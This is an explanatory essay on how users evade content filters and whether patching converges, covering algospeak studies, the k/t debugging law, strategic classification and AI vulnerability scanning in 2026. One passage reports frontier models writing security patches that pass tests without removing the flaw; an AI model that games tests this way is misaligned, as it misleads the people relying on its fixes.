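Some codes barely need to change. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful teenage videos from two Chinese apps, Douyin and Kwai. At least 11.05% had coded terms in their titles, captions or other text, and the 13 types of code had stable meanings that the community recognised. If the platforms had blocked these codes quickly, users would probably have had to keep replacing them. But all the videos came from recommendation feeds, so they had already got past moderation, and the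 figure doesn't measure how many coded videos the platforms caught.

### Evading rules that may not exist

A Roblox player sees hash signs when the filter blocks a word, but someone who posts a video may see only that few people watched it. That could mean that the platform suppressed the video or that it was dull, so creators guess at the reason and copy each other's precautions.

In the summer of 2025, people posting about the protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids called the protests a "music festival". They thought platforms were hiding news of the protests, but Aleksic found no evidence of this. BBC News reported that viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and engaged more with videos that used the code. Those videos therefore did better than ordinary videos about the protests, which convinced people that the censorship was real.

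YouTube told the BBC that it has no list of banned words, and Meta and TikTok also denied suppressing posts in this way. Creators have reasons to doubt these denials. Leaked documents in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by people it considered ugly or poor, and Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025. The University of Illinois paper *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) adds that TikTok publishes no moderation statistics that would let outsiders check the complaints. The users who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

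The largest study of how creators alter words to evade moderation suggests that their beliefs about the rules matter at least as much as the rules. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin. Zhao used a language model to find words in which creators had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, then checked the results by hand and built a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one of these terms. Both figures are minimums because Zhao did not count emojis or code words.

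Most of the time, though, the creators didn't alter the words. They altered words about killing more often than any other group of words, but still only 5.5% of the time. Their choices also differed from the advice of commercial tools that tell creators which words are risky. In a sample of captions, two such tools together flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 35.7%. The tools also raised thousands of flags on words that the creators had mostly left unchanged.

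Creators often altered superlatives such as "most" and "first". Chinese law prohibits absolute claims in advertising, but a Douyin vice-president said the platform's restrictions applied to e-commerce and not to ordinary users, and he dismissed the circulating lists of supposedly sensitive words as rumours. Creators paid some attention to the actual rule, altering superlatives 3.0% of the time in videos with a sponsor's advertisement, compared with 2.2% in other videos the same channels posted on the same days. But they still altered superlatives in those other videos, to which, according to Douyin, the rule did not apply.

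In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok users had begun using algospeak even in posts at little risk of removal, as wordplay or to signal their politics. A rise in altered words is therefore weak evidence that a platform has tightened its filter or that the filter is failing.

### What a disguise costs

Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos. He told the BBC that "a large part of the audience won't know who you're talking about". The German broadcaster DW's videos about drug policy or extremism sometimes get flagged almost immediately, so its staff replace letters with symbols and numbers. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, they explained that they avoid euphemisms because a euphemism may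 make sense only to one group or in one language.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this limit mathematically. Let *d* be the amount of disguise, *U(d)* the share of the audience that still understands the message, and *D(d)* the probability that the filter detects it. The sender wants to choose the *d* that gives the largest value of

reach = *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*)

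Both *U* and *D* fall as the disguise gets heavier. Fillies and colleagues model understanding as an S-shaped curve:

*U(d)* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

β is the amount of disguise at which half the audience no longer understands, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. People who share a lot of background can follow a heavier disguise, so their β is higher.

These invented numbers for the marb forum illustrate how a patch affects this choice. Before the patch, the filter catches 60% of messages that replace the vowel with a digit. After the patch, it catches 95%.

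| Disguise | Readers who understand | Caught before the patch | Reach before | Caught after the patch | Reach after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| A digit for the vowel | 90% | 60% | 36% | 95% | 4.5% |
| "The stone" | 30% | 10% | 27% | 10% | 27% |

Before the patch, the member's best option was the digit, with a reach of 36%. His best option is now the code word, with a reach of 27%. He still gets through, and the moderator will need another patch, but fewer people receive the message. However, if enough regulars learn the code that 70% of readers understand it, its reach rises to 63%, higher than the digit's reach before the patch. The moderator's gain therefore depends on how slowly readers learn a new disguise and how soon she can block it without banning an ordinary word.

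To measure the trade-off, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised them in seven ways, changing between one and five words each time, which produced 700 messages. They tested seven language models on detecting the misinformation and, separately, on reconstructing the original words.

Half the statements escaped detection once they contained about 1.7 to 3.7 code words, depending on the model. But the models could work out the originals less than half the time after only 0.5 to 1.2 code words, so the statements became too hard to understand before they got past the filter. Simple misspellings were easier to understand, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the models, could reconstruct most of them. But it still flagged more than 80% of the statements after five changes.

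When the researchers respelled a word as a different real word, three of the models let half the statements through after three or four changes, yet could still reconstruct more than half of the altered words after five. A filter that restored the words before judging the statement might catch some of what these models let through.

The readers in this experiment were language models with no shared history. Members of a real group would probably understand more than the models did because they know each other's codes, and an outsider might understand less. The experiment also covered only written English on one subject. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who invent variants of banned terms and also communicate through images and sounds, which a viewer may understand immediately but a text filter cannot read.

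A disguise therefore mainly excludes people who have not learned it. This is a problem for someone trying to spread misinformation to millions, but less of one for a closed group whose members know the code, although the group becomes harder for others to find and join. If Instagram's bans had this effect, they would have left smaller communities of more committed people, which could explain why the remaining members looked more engaged in the study by Chancellor and colleagues.

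## If every reported failure is fixed, how quickly do failures become rare?

Patching is most likely to reach a stable state when users don't invent new evasions. Suppose a filter starts with a fixed number of holes, meaning evasions it doesn't catch. Users find the holes by chance, someone reports each failure immediately, and the operator permanently closes that hole without opening another. Software engineers have studied this case for decades because it also describes debugging in simple terms. A program ships with bugs, customers run into them, and the developers fix each one they hear about.

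If every reported failure is fixed, failures become rare, but slowly. In a large system, halving the failure rate requires roughly doubling the total testing done so far.

### Where the k/t law comes from

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain this slow progress. Let *E_i* be the probability that a single trial hits hole *i*. In moderation, a trial is one attempt to post something banned. The chance that one trial misses the hole is 1 − *E_i*, so the chance that *t* trials in a row all miss it is (1 − *E_i*)^*t*. When *E_i* is small, this is very close to

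*p_i* = e^(−*E_i* *t*)

Each hole's chance of survival therefore falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If one attempt in 10 hits a hole, that hole has about a 37% chance of surviving 10 attempts and almost no chance of surviving 100.

The failure rate of the whole filter, *E*, adds up the holes, counting each by its chance of still being open:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *E_i* e^(−*E_i* *t*)

A sum of exponentials can fall much more slowly than a single exponential. This happens because common holes cause nearly all the failures at first, but once the operator has closed them, most of the remaining failures come from rarer holes, which take longer to turn up.

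There is a limit to how slow the fall can be. Every failure leads to one closed hole, so the number of open holes, *N*, shrinks at the rate at which failures occur:

d*N* = −*E* d*t*

Since holes only ever close, the failure rate never rises. Each of the first *t* trials was therefore at least as likely to fail as the next one is, and the operator should have closed at least *E* × *t* holes by now. The operator can't have closed more holes than the filter had at the start, *N*₀. It follows that

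*E* ≤ *k*/*t*

where *k* is a constant smaller than *N*₀. Brady and colleagues reached this bound through an analogy with heat, treating 1/*t* as the temperature of the software. Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996, under narrower assumptions.

An operator can use the bound without knowing anything about the filter's remaining holes. If the operator has patched the filter 20 times over 10,000 evasion attempts, the failure rate should now be at most about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%.

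Brady and colleagues also make the stronger claim that large systems come close to the bound, so that *E* ≈ *k*/*t*. This applies when the number of trials is much larger than the original number of holes but much smaller than the number of different inputs the system could receive. The holes must also vary enormously in how common they are, with roughly as many in each tenfold band. For example, there would be about as many holes that between one attempt in 100 and one in 1,000 hits as holes that between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 hits.

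If the holes are all alike, the law does not hold. Ten holes that each let through one attempt in 100 give a failure rate of 0.1 at the start, 0.037 after 100 trials and less than 0.00001 after 1,000. A filter with a few similar holes can therefore be fully patched quickly. The mathematics does not guarantee that a system's holes vary widely in size, so measurements are needed to show whether they do in a real system.

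### Four holes in the marb filter

Suppose the filter on the marb forum has four holes. One attempt in 10 hits the first, one in 100 the second, one in 1,000 the third and one in 10,000 the fourth. The moderator closes each hole the first time somebody gets through it. These are the expected results:

| Attempts so far | Failure rate | Holes still open, on average | Main cause of the remaining failures |
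|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 4 | The one-in-10 hole (90%) |
| 10 | 0.047 | 3.3 | The one-in-10 hole (78%) |
| 100 | 0.0047 | 2.3 | The one-in-100 hole (78%) |
| 1,000 | 0.00046 | 1.3 | The one-in-1,000 hole (80%) |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.4 | The one-in-10,000 hole (nearly all) |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes about ten times as many total attempts. If members make 10 attempts a day, the failure rate is 0.047 after the first day and 0.0047 after the tenth. The next tenfold drop comes on day 100, and the one after that on day 1,000, nearly three years from the start.

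After ten days, failures have fallen by 96%, but more than half the holes are still open. The moderator found the most common holes first because people kept running into them, and closing those holes removed most of the failures. Nobody has reported the remaining holes because people rarely run into them. Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law, in which debugging removes the fewest bugs it could while still passing the same tests.

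With only four holes, the patching eventually ends. After 100,000 attempts, the fourth hole is almost certainly closed, the failure rate is about five in a billion, and the moderator has a stable rule set. If the filter also had holes that one attempt in a million or a billion would hit, the failure rate would keep declining slowly.

Under this model, more holes survive in the parts of a system that people seldom use, because those parts get less testing. If two languages start with similar holes and one accounts for a hundredth as many messages, the filter will eventually fail about 100 times as often per message in that language, so both languages will produce about the same number of failures. An operator who looks only at the average failure rate across all messages would not see how badly the filter works for speakers of the rarer language.

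### Do software flaws run out?

The *k*/*t* pattern appeared in data before anyone had explained it. In 1984 Adams published a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. According to Brady and colleagues, his figures showed nearly the same spread of failure rates, over several orders of magnitude, in a large number of products. The spread matched their law among the rarer bugs, but among common bugs, the number of bugs fell somewhat faster with rising failure rate than the law predicts. The match depends on how one reads Adams's tables, because Brady and colleagues think he misdescribed what the tables measured. Engineers also had a rule of thumb, consistent with the law, that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing if it must run for 10,000 hours between failures.

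Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, are more like evasions than ordinary bugs are, because people look for them rather than finding them by accident. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla tested whether vulnerabilities were running out. He used a public database to follow four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear fall in the rate of discovery. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline.

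If the rate is constant, the supply of flaws is so large that removing one makes little difference to what attackers can find. Rescorla therefore doubted that finding and publishing flaws reduced the cost of break-ins. But his data could not rule out a slow decline, because he tested for straight-line and exponential falls, and a *k*/*t* curve is nearly flat after the first few years.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) did find that vulnerability reports declined for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each vulnerability through the history of the source code to find when it first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Even so, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of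 them.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how failures decline. Only one fitted acceptably, a logarithmic model in which the rate of discovery eventually falls as 1/*t*. Under that model, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws. On the same curve, the rate would take about another 14 years to halve again. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set.

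A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the same conclusion. It followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell in both. The improvement came mainly from repairs, since new code was not reliably safer than old code. Some of the fall may only reflect that people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions.

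All these studies count reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, had few known vulnerabilities until the discovery of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 brought it money and attention. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that OpenSSL's developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, and concludes that a low count may mean only that a project makes little effort to find vulnerabilities.

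An operator can even bring the count of reported failures to zero by refusing reports. Stenberg (2026), who leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, describes how its exhausted maintainers took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports. The break did not make curl any safer, and Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private email that month.

### What AI has found in 2026

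AI searches of some of the world's most heavily tested software provide a new check on how many bugs remain after decades of patching. In early 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, scanned Firefox with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs as a result. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that this first evaluation led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

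Brady and colleagues noted that a testing team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that a different tester who takes over the "finished" software often finds important bugs quickly. The debugging model would predict this. A low failure rate describes only the inputs that the previous testers tried. The filter on the marb forum could likewise look nearly perfect until members of another forum arrived with different habits.

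In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and argues that defenders can "finally find them all". If he is right, AI could find in a few years all the defects that would take centuries to discover by chance.

Curl's record suggests that the project is not close to running out of old flaws. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg proposed testing this by checking whether newly reported flaws are increasingly ones that developers introduced recently. In April 2026, the age of curl's newly reported vulnerabilities had not begun to fall. A moderator could use the same test by running each newly reported evasion through old versions of the filter. If most of them would have worked two years ago, the filter's original holes have not run out.

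The first Mythos scan of curl, in May, reported five vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed one. Stenberg wrote that new flaws were "slowly becoming harder" to find after the earlier AI scans. But the next three releases, up to October, fixed another 49 vulnerabilities. An Anthropic researcher using a newer scanning service had found one of them, which was among the most serious in years. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

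Most of what AI finds is much less serious. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November the same service sent curl a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems "that no user ever ran into". In the model, these problems have a tiny *E_i*, so fixing them barely changes the failure rate for ordinary users. It mainly helps against an attacker who searches with similar AI.

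Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

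Those figures exaggerate the gap. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with the same AI and quietly repair in their own products. Many entries are also unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Fixing is still a bottleneck, though. Curl's maintainers had not dealt with 11 of the 41 genuine problems in their batch when Stenberg wrote about it. Once reports arrive faster than the staff can handle them, better detection lengthens the queue, but the number of holes closed each week depends on the staff.

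AI can also write patches, but they are often incomplete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions, and both had a low success rate. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The moderator on the marb forum would make the same mistake if she blocked one spelling and marked the whole family as closed.

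### Where moderation departs from the model

In the model, each hole causes one failure because the operator closes it immediately afterwards, so a filter with four holes can fail only four times. On a real platform, people share the holes they find. If 500 members use a new spelling before the moderator blocks it, that hole causes at least 500 failures, and the delay before the patch matters as much as the number of holes. If nobody reports a hole, as with Toontown's furniture codes, it may never be closed.

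Product changes can also open new holes, as the furniture did. Brady and colleagues worked out the effect of a steady supply of new defects when they applied their mathematics to mutations in living things. If *m* is the average number of new holes per trial, then

d*N* = (*m* − *E*) d*t*

and the failure rate follows

*E* ≈ *k*/*t* + *m*

The first term shrinks as the operator fixes the original holes, but the second does not. If changes to the marb forum open one new hole for every 1,000 attempts, the failure rate will settle near one in 1,000 however long the moderator keeps patching, even though she fixes every failure immediately. She can lower that rate only by opening fewer holes. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities came from code added or changed after the study began.

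Evaders also search for holes, while the model's users find them by accident. After 1,000 attempts on the four-hole filter, only about one random attempt in 2,200 gets through, but a program that made 10,000 random attempts overnight would have nearly a three-in-four chance of finding at least one hole. Rescorla cites an argument by Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the *k*/*t* paper, that this favours attackers because they need only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all.

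People searching for failures can also learn from each patch. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes a fix, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. When a filter starts blocking a spelling, evaders can likewise look for similar spellings that still get through.

The model also assumes that each hole's *E_i* stays the same while the operator closes the others. That is reasonable for bugs, since a customer who stops running into one does not go looking for another. But suppose everyone who used the one-in-10 hole on the marb forum switches to the one-in-100 hole after the patch. The second hole now lets through 11 attempts in every 100, and the failure rate returns to what it was before the patch.

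## Does patching converge when users respond to each patch?

When one evasion stops working, its users usually switch to another, so failures need not follow the slow *k*/*t* decline seen in debugging. Whether patching reaches a stable state depends on how many other evasions users can switch to and whether the operator keeps the old patches in place.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, the task of building a classifier for people who change what they submit to get the decision they want. A common example is a loan applicant who opens several credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who respells a banned word is doing much the same thing. In theory, patching can reach a stable rule set even against users who respond perfectly to every patch, but only if a perfect filter exists and users never invent a rewording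 the operator had not foreseen.

### A map of possible rewordings

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) calculated how many mistakes an operator may have to make before the mistakes stop. They represent users' options for rewording messages as a manipulation graph. Each point is a possible message, and a line joins two messages if someone who wants to send one would settle for sending the other. On the marb forum, lines run from the plain word to the version with a digit and to the version with spaces, but no line runs to "the stone" until enough readers have learned the code.

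Δ is the largest number of rewordings that any one message on the map has. If the message with the most rewordings has 40, Δ is 40. The moderator has a set of candidate filters, *H*, and |*H*| is the number of filters in it.

Messages arrive one at a time. The moderator publishes a filter, and the next user checks it. If it blocks his message but allows a rewording available to him, he sends the rewording. The moderator sees only the message that was sent, then learns whether the original was banned or harmless. A mistake is either a banned message that gets through or a harmless one whose author could find no permitted wording. Users may arrive in the order that is worst for the moderator.

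### How a sensible method can fail for ever

If users do not adapt, the moderator can use the halving algorithm. She checks what each remaining candidate filter would do with a message and follows the majority. Whenever the majority is wrong, she discards every candidate in it, which is at least half of those remaining. If she starts with 1,000 candidates and one of them is perfect, she can make at most nine mistakes. A million candidates would raise the limit only to 19, because the limit grows in proportion to ln|*H*|, where |*H*| is the number of candidates she starts with.

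Once users respond to the filter, the same method can make a mistake on every message. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this with a star-shaped map, in which one central message is connected to Δ outer ones.

On the marb forum, the central message could be a harmless question about marble worktops, and the outer messages could be 40 rephrasings of it. Sellers of marb use 39 of these phrasings as code, and the moderator does not know which one is clean. Each of her 40 candidate filters allows a different one of the phrasings and blocks everything else, including the original question. The perfect filter is the one that allows the clean phrasing.

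Someone now wants to ask about worktops. Any of the 40 filters would let him through if the moderator used it alone, because he could switch to the phrasing it allows. But she follows the majority, and 39 of the 40 block any given phrasing, so her combined filter blocks his question however he words it. This is a mistake, but she cannot discard any candidate because of it, since each would have let him through on its own. The same thing happens to everyone who asks later.

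The moderator could instead consider what would happen to each message after its author reworded it. All 40 candidates would eventually let the worktop question through, so she allows the original question and blocks the 40 rephrasings. A seller whose coded phrasing no longer works then sends the original question. If the moderator knew which phrasing he had started from, she could discard the candidate that allows it. But she sees only the question, so again she learns nothing, and sellers keep getting through.

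### A limit on the number of mistakes

The repaired algorithm requires fewer votes. The moderator allows a message if at least 1 in Δ + 2 of the remaining candidates would allow it. With 40 rewordings, that is 1 in 42, so one vote out of 40 is enough. Her filter then allows all 40 phrasings and still blocks the original question, which no candidate allows. When a seller uses one of the coded phrasings, the moderator can see which one it was and discard the candidate that allowed it. After at most 39 of these mistakes, only the perfect filter is left.

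The same reasoning works on any map, because every mistake removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates. If a banned message gets through, at least that share of candidates would have allowed it, and the moderator discards them all.

If the filter blocks a harmless message, its author had at most Δ + 1 options: the original and its rewordings. Fewer than 1 in Δ + 2 of the candidates allowed each option, so more than 1 in Δ + 2 must have blocked every option. The moderator discards those. The perfect filter always survives, so after *M* mistakes

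(1 − 1/(Δ + 2))^*M* × |*H*| ≥ 1

which gives

*M* ≤ (Δ + 2) ln|*H*|

Ignoring constants, the limit is Δ ln|*H*| mistakes. For 1,000 candidate filters and 40 rewordings, that is about 276. The exact formula gives 290, compared with nine when users don't adapt.

No fixed procedure can do much better on every map. On the star, whatever filter the moderator publishes, each mistake rules out at most one candidate, so users can force at least Δ − 1 mistakes (39 in this example).

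The number of rewordings affects the limit on mistakes much more than the number of candidate filters does. Doubling the candidate filters from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 29 mistakes to the limit, while doubling the rewordings from 40 to 80 nearly doubles the limit. This is a reason to prefer broad patches. For example, turning digits back into letters makes the filter treat all the spellings with digits as one message, which lowers Δ.

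The limit is on the number of mistakes, not the time they take, so 290 mistakes could be spread over a week or ten years. It also depends on the moderator learning of each mistake and patching the filter before the next message arrives.

### When no filter is perfect or the map changes

A perfect filter must allow some set of messages that every harmless message can be reworded into and no banned message can. Such a set may not exist. If sellers call marb "the stone" and other members need the same words to talk about stone, a filter that uses only the text must either let the sellers' messages through or block the other members' messages.

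If none of the candidates is perfect, the limit becomes

*e*(Δ + 2)(ln|*H*| + OPT)

where *e* is about 2.72 and OPT is the number of mistakes the best candidate would have made. In the worst case, users can force any fixed procedure to make at least Δ × OPT mistakes. If the best candidate gets one message in 10,000 wrong, they could therefore keep the moderator's error rate at 40 in 10,000 for as long as she goes on patching. This is a steady level of failures instead of a stable rule set.

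Choosing filters at random can help. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the moderator draws a filter at random and users see which one she drew before they respond, the factor Δ disappears. Her extra mistakes compared with the best candidate then grow roughly as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of messages. With 1,000 candidates, and ignoring constants, these extra mistakes are 1.9% of a million messages but 0.19% of a billion. The result requires that the order of users does not depend on her draws. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) derives limits for random choice when a perfect filter does exist.

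But the method requires the moderator to let everything through at random moments, so that people post without disguise and she can see what they would otherwise have reworded. A company running chat for children could hardly do that.

All these limits also assume that the moderator's map of rewordings is correct. She can safely include rewordings that nobody can use, although this raises Δ. Leaving out a usable one is more serious. When her filter blocks a harmless message, the algorithm makes her discard every candidate filter that blocks all the rewordings of that message on her map. She will therefore discard the perfect filter if the only rewording it allows is missing from her map.

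When users invent a new rewording, the filter has another phrase to block. A filter that allowed "the stone" may have been perfect until sellers adopted the phrase, and the moderator could not have predicted that change from her record of past mistakes.

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how spammers responded to a series of filter changes in the 2000s. When filters learned to judge the words in an email, spammers put the words in a picture. When many email providers blocked pictures stored on the web, spammers put the pictures in the message itself. Providers then looked for identical pictures arriving in bulk, so spammers made each copy slightly different.

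*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) relaxes the assumption by giving the moderator a list of possible maps instead of one. If the true map is on the list and never changes, her guaranteed limit on mistakes grows only slowly as more messages arrive. If users' options keep changing, the limit rises by roughly Δ each time a user has options that the best map on the list gets wrong. If that happens at a steady rate, mistakes can too. Even then, every rewording must appear on at least one listed map, so the theory doesn't cover a code that the moderator never imagined.

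Their paper also contains a case in which patching stops after one mistake. If people can reword any message into any other, a filter that allows anything lets everyone through, so the moderator can only allow everything or block everything. She learns from her first mistake which of the two she should have chosen, and patching converges on a filter that treats all messages the same.

In these models, users can inspect the filter before they respond. Keeping it secret, as Roblox tries to do, can backfire. In an example from *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), there are two candidate filters, one of them perfect, and no message has more than two rewordings. The operator still never stops making mistakes, because users choose whichever wording has worked best on average, including under earlier filters.

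### Retraining as a feedback loop

Operators of trained classifiers rarely have a list of candidate filters or a map of how users can reword messages. They collect recent messages and retrain. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study when repeated retraining reaches a stable state. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as a filter does when people rewrite their messages because of it.

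Let θ stand for the filter's settings. Each choice of θ leads users to send a certain mix of messages. The operator retrains by finding the settings that give the smallest average error, or loss, on that mix. Users then respond to the new settings, and the operator retrains again. Whether this converges depends on three quantities:

- ε is the users' sensitivity, meaning how much the mix of messages changes for each unit of change in the filter.
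- β measures how strongly the correction that a message calls for can change when the message or the settings change slightly.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best value.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. Each round reduces the distance to that point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is γ/β or larger, retraining can fail to converge.

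For the marb forum, suppose the moderator scores how heavily each message is disguised, and θ is the score her filter is tuned to handle. With θ at zero, messages average 10 points because of typing errors and jokes. For every point she adds to θ, members add ε points of disguise. At each retraining she sets θ to the latest average, so

θ_next = 10 + εθ

If she measures loss by squared error, β and γ are equal, and retraining converges when ε is below 1.

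| Retraining | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| In the long run | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit |

If ε is 0.5, members respond to each patch with a smaller change than the moderator's, and the filter's distance from 20 halves each time. When the filter is at 20, their average response is also 20, so retraining returns the same filter. If ε is 1.2, members respond with a larger change than the moderator's, and each step is larger than the last.

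On a real forum, members could disguise their posts only so much before readers stopped understanding them. They would then have to give up, accept being blocked more often, or move to another channel, such as pictures. ε is therefore likely to fall as disguises get heavier and to jump when somebody finds a new channel.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real data about loan applicants but simulated how the applicants would respond. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about any particular platform until someone measures ε there. An operator could estimate ε by giving two similar groups of users slightly different filters and comparing what each group sends.

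The theorem also assumes that the same filter always produces the same mix of messages. But forum members remember the evasions they have learned. If the moderator brought back last year's filter, members who had since learned to say "the stone" would have no need to return to misspellings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out this limitation in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* and describe later work in which people's response develops over time. Retraining can still converge in that setting, under a stricter version of the sensitivity condition.

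### A stable filter can be a bad one

At a stable point, the operator has no reason to change the filter, because it is the best one for the messages she is now receiving. Another filter might do better once users had responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the filter helps to produce the data the operator collects, so she never finds a reason in those data to doubt it.

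In the example with ε at 0.5, the stable point is also the best setting. But *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that this no longer holds if the filter also affects how varied the messages are.

Suppose a filter tuned to heavier disguise makes members try a wider range of tricks. Their disguise scores have a standard deviation of 2 points when θ is zero, and this grows by half a point for each point of θ. Retraining still leads to a θ of 20. The filter is then right on average, but the standard deviation is 12, so the average squared error is 144.

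If the moderator held θ at 8 instead, members would average 14 points with a standard deviation of 6. Her filter would stay 6 points below their average, but the average squared error would be 36 + 36 = 72, half that at the stable point. She would not find this setting by retraining, because fitting the newest messages would move θ from 8 to 14, then to 17, and back towards 20.

Kabra and Patel also show that retraining never settles exactly if the operator uses the same number of messages each time, because every sample is slightly different. If the standard deviation stays at 2 and the moderator retrains on 100 messages at a time, θ will keep moving around 20 by about a quarter of a point, so later patches will hardly matter. Penalizing large changes more heavily over time would stop this movement.

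### Why old evasions come back

Retraining can also cycle forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable point, which fits a moderator who cannot check every message for both digits and spaces. Let θ be the share of her effort that goes on digits. If θ is at least one half, all the members use spaces, and otherwise they all use digits. Each time she retrains, she puts all her effort into the trick she has just seen, so θ alternates between 1 and 0 and she is always watching for the wrong trick. Keeping θ at one half would cut the squared error to a quarter, but retraining never keeps it there because the latest evasions are always all digits or all spaces.

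Real users don't all switch at once, but cycles can also occur when both sides adapt gradually. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved this in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* for zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. When players shift step by step towards whatever has been working, almost every course of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This remains true if the two sides learn by different rules of this type, and in networks of more than two competitors.

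On the marb forum, members would gradually switch to spaces while the moderator was still concentrating on digits. When she turned her attention to spaces, they would gradually switch back, so the share of messages getting through would rise and fall. Someone who looked only at yearly averages could mistake this for a steady failure rate, although the moderator would keep fighting the same two tricks.

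She could end the cycle by keeping both patches permanently. Old evasions come back only if she retires old rules, which she might do because they take too much computing time or, like the patch that deleted spaces, block too many harmless messages.

### Which spam tricks died out?

Email spam is a good test of this idea because researchers have kept both the spam and the old filters. SpamAssassin, a free filter, checks each email against hundreds of rules, most of which look for a particular trick, and adds up the scores. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) compared six releases from 2002 to 2009. The first had 655 rules. Over the next five, the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, which left 475. They retired old rules on a large scale, as a cycle requires.

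Guerra and colleagues ran all six releases on 2.2 million spam emails collected between 1998 and 2010. Each release's new rules matched the most spam around the time the release came out and then matched less and less, except for those in the newest release, which spammers had had little time to react to. Release 3.2.0 was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the year before it came out, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

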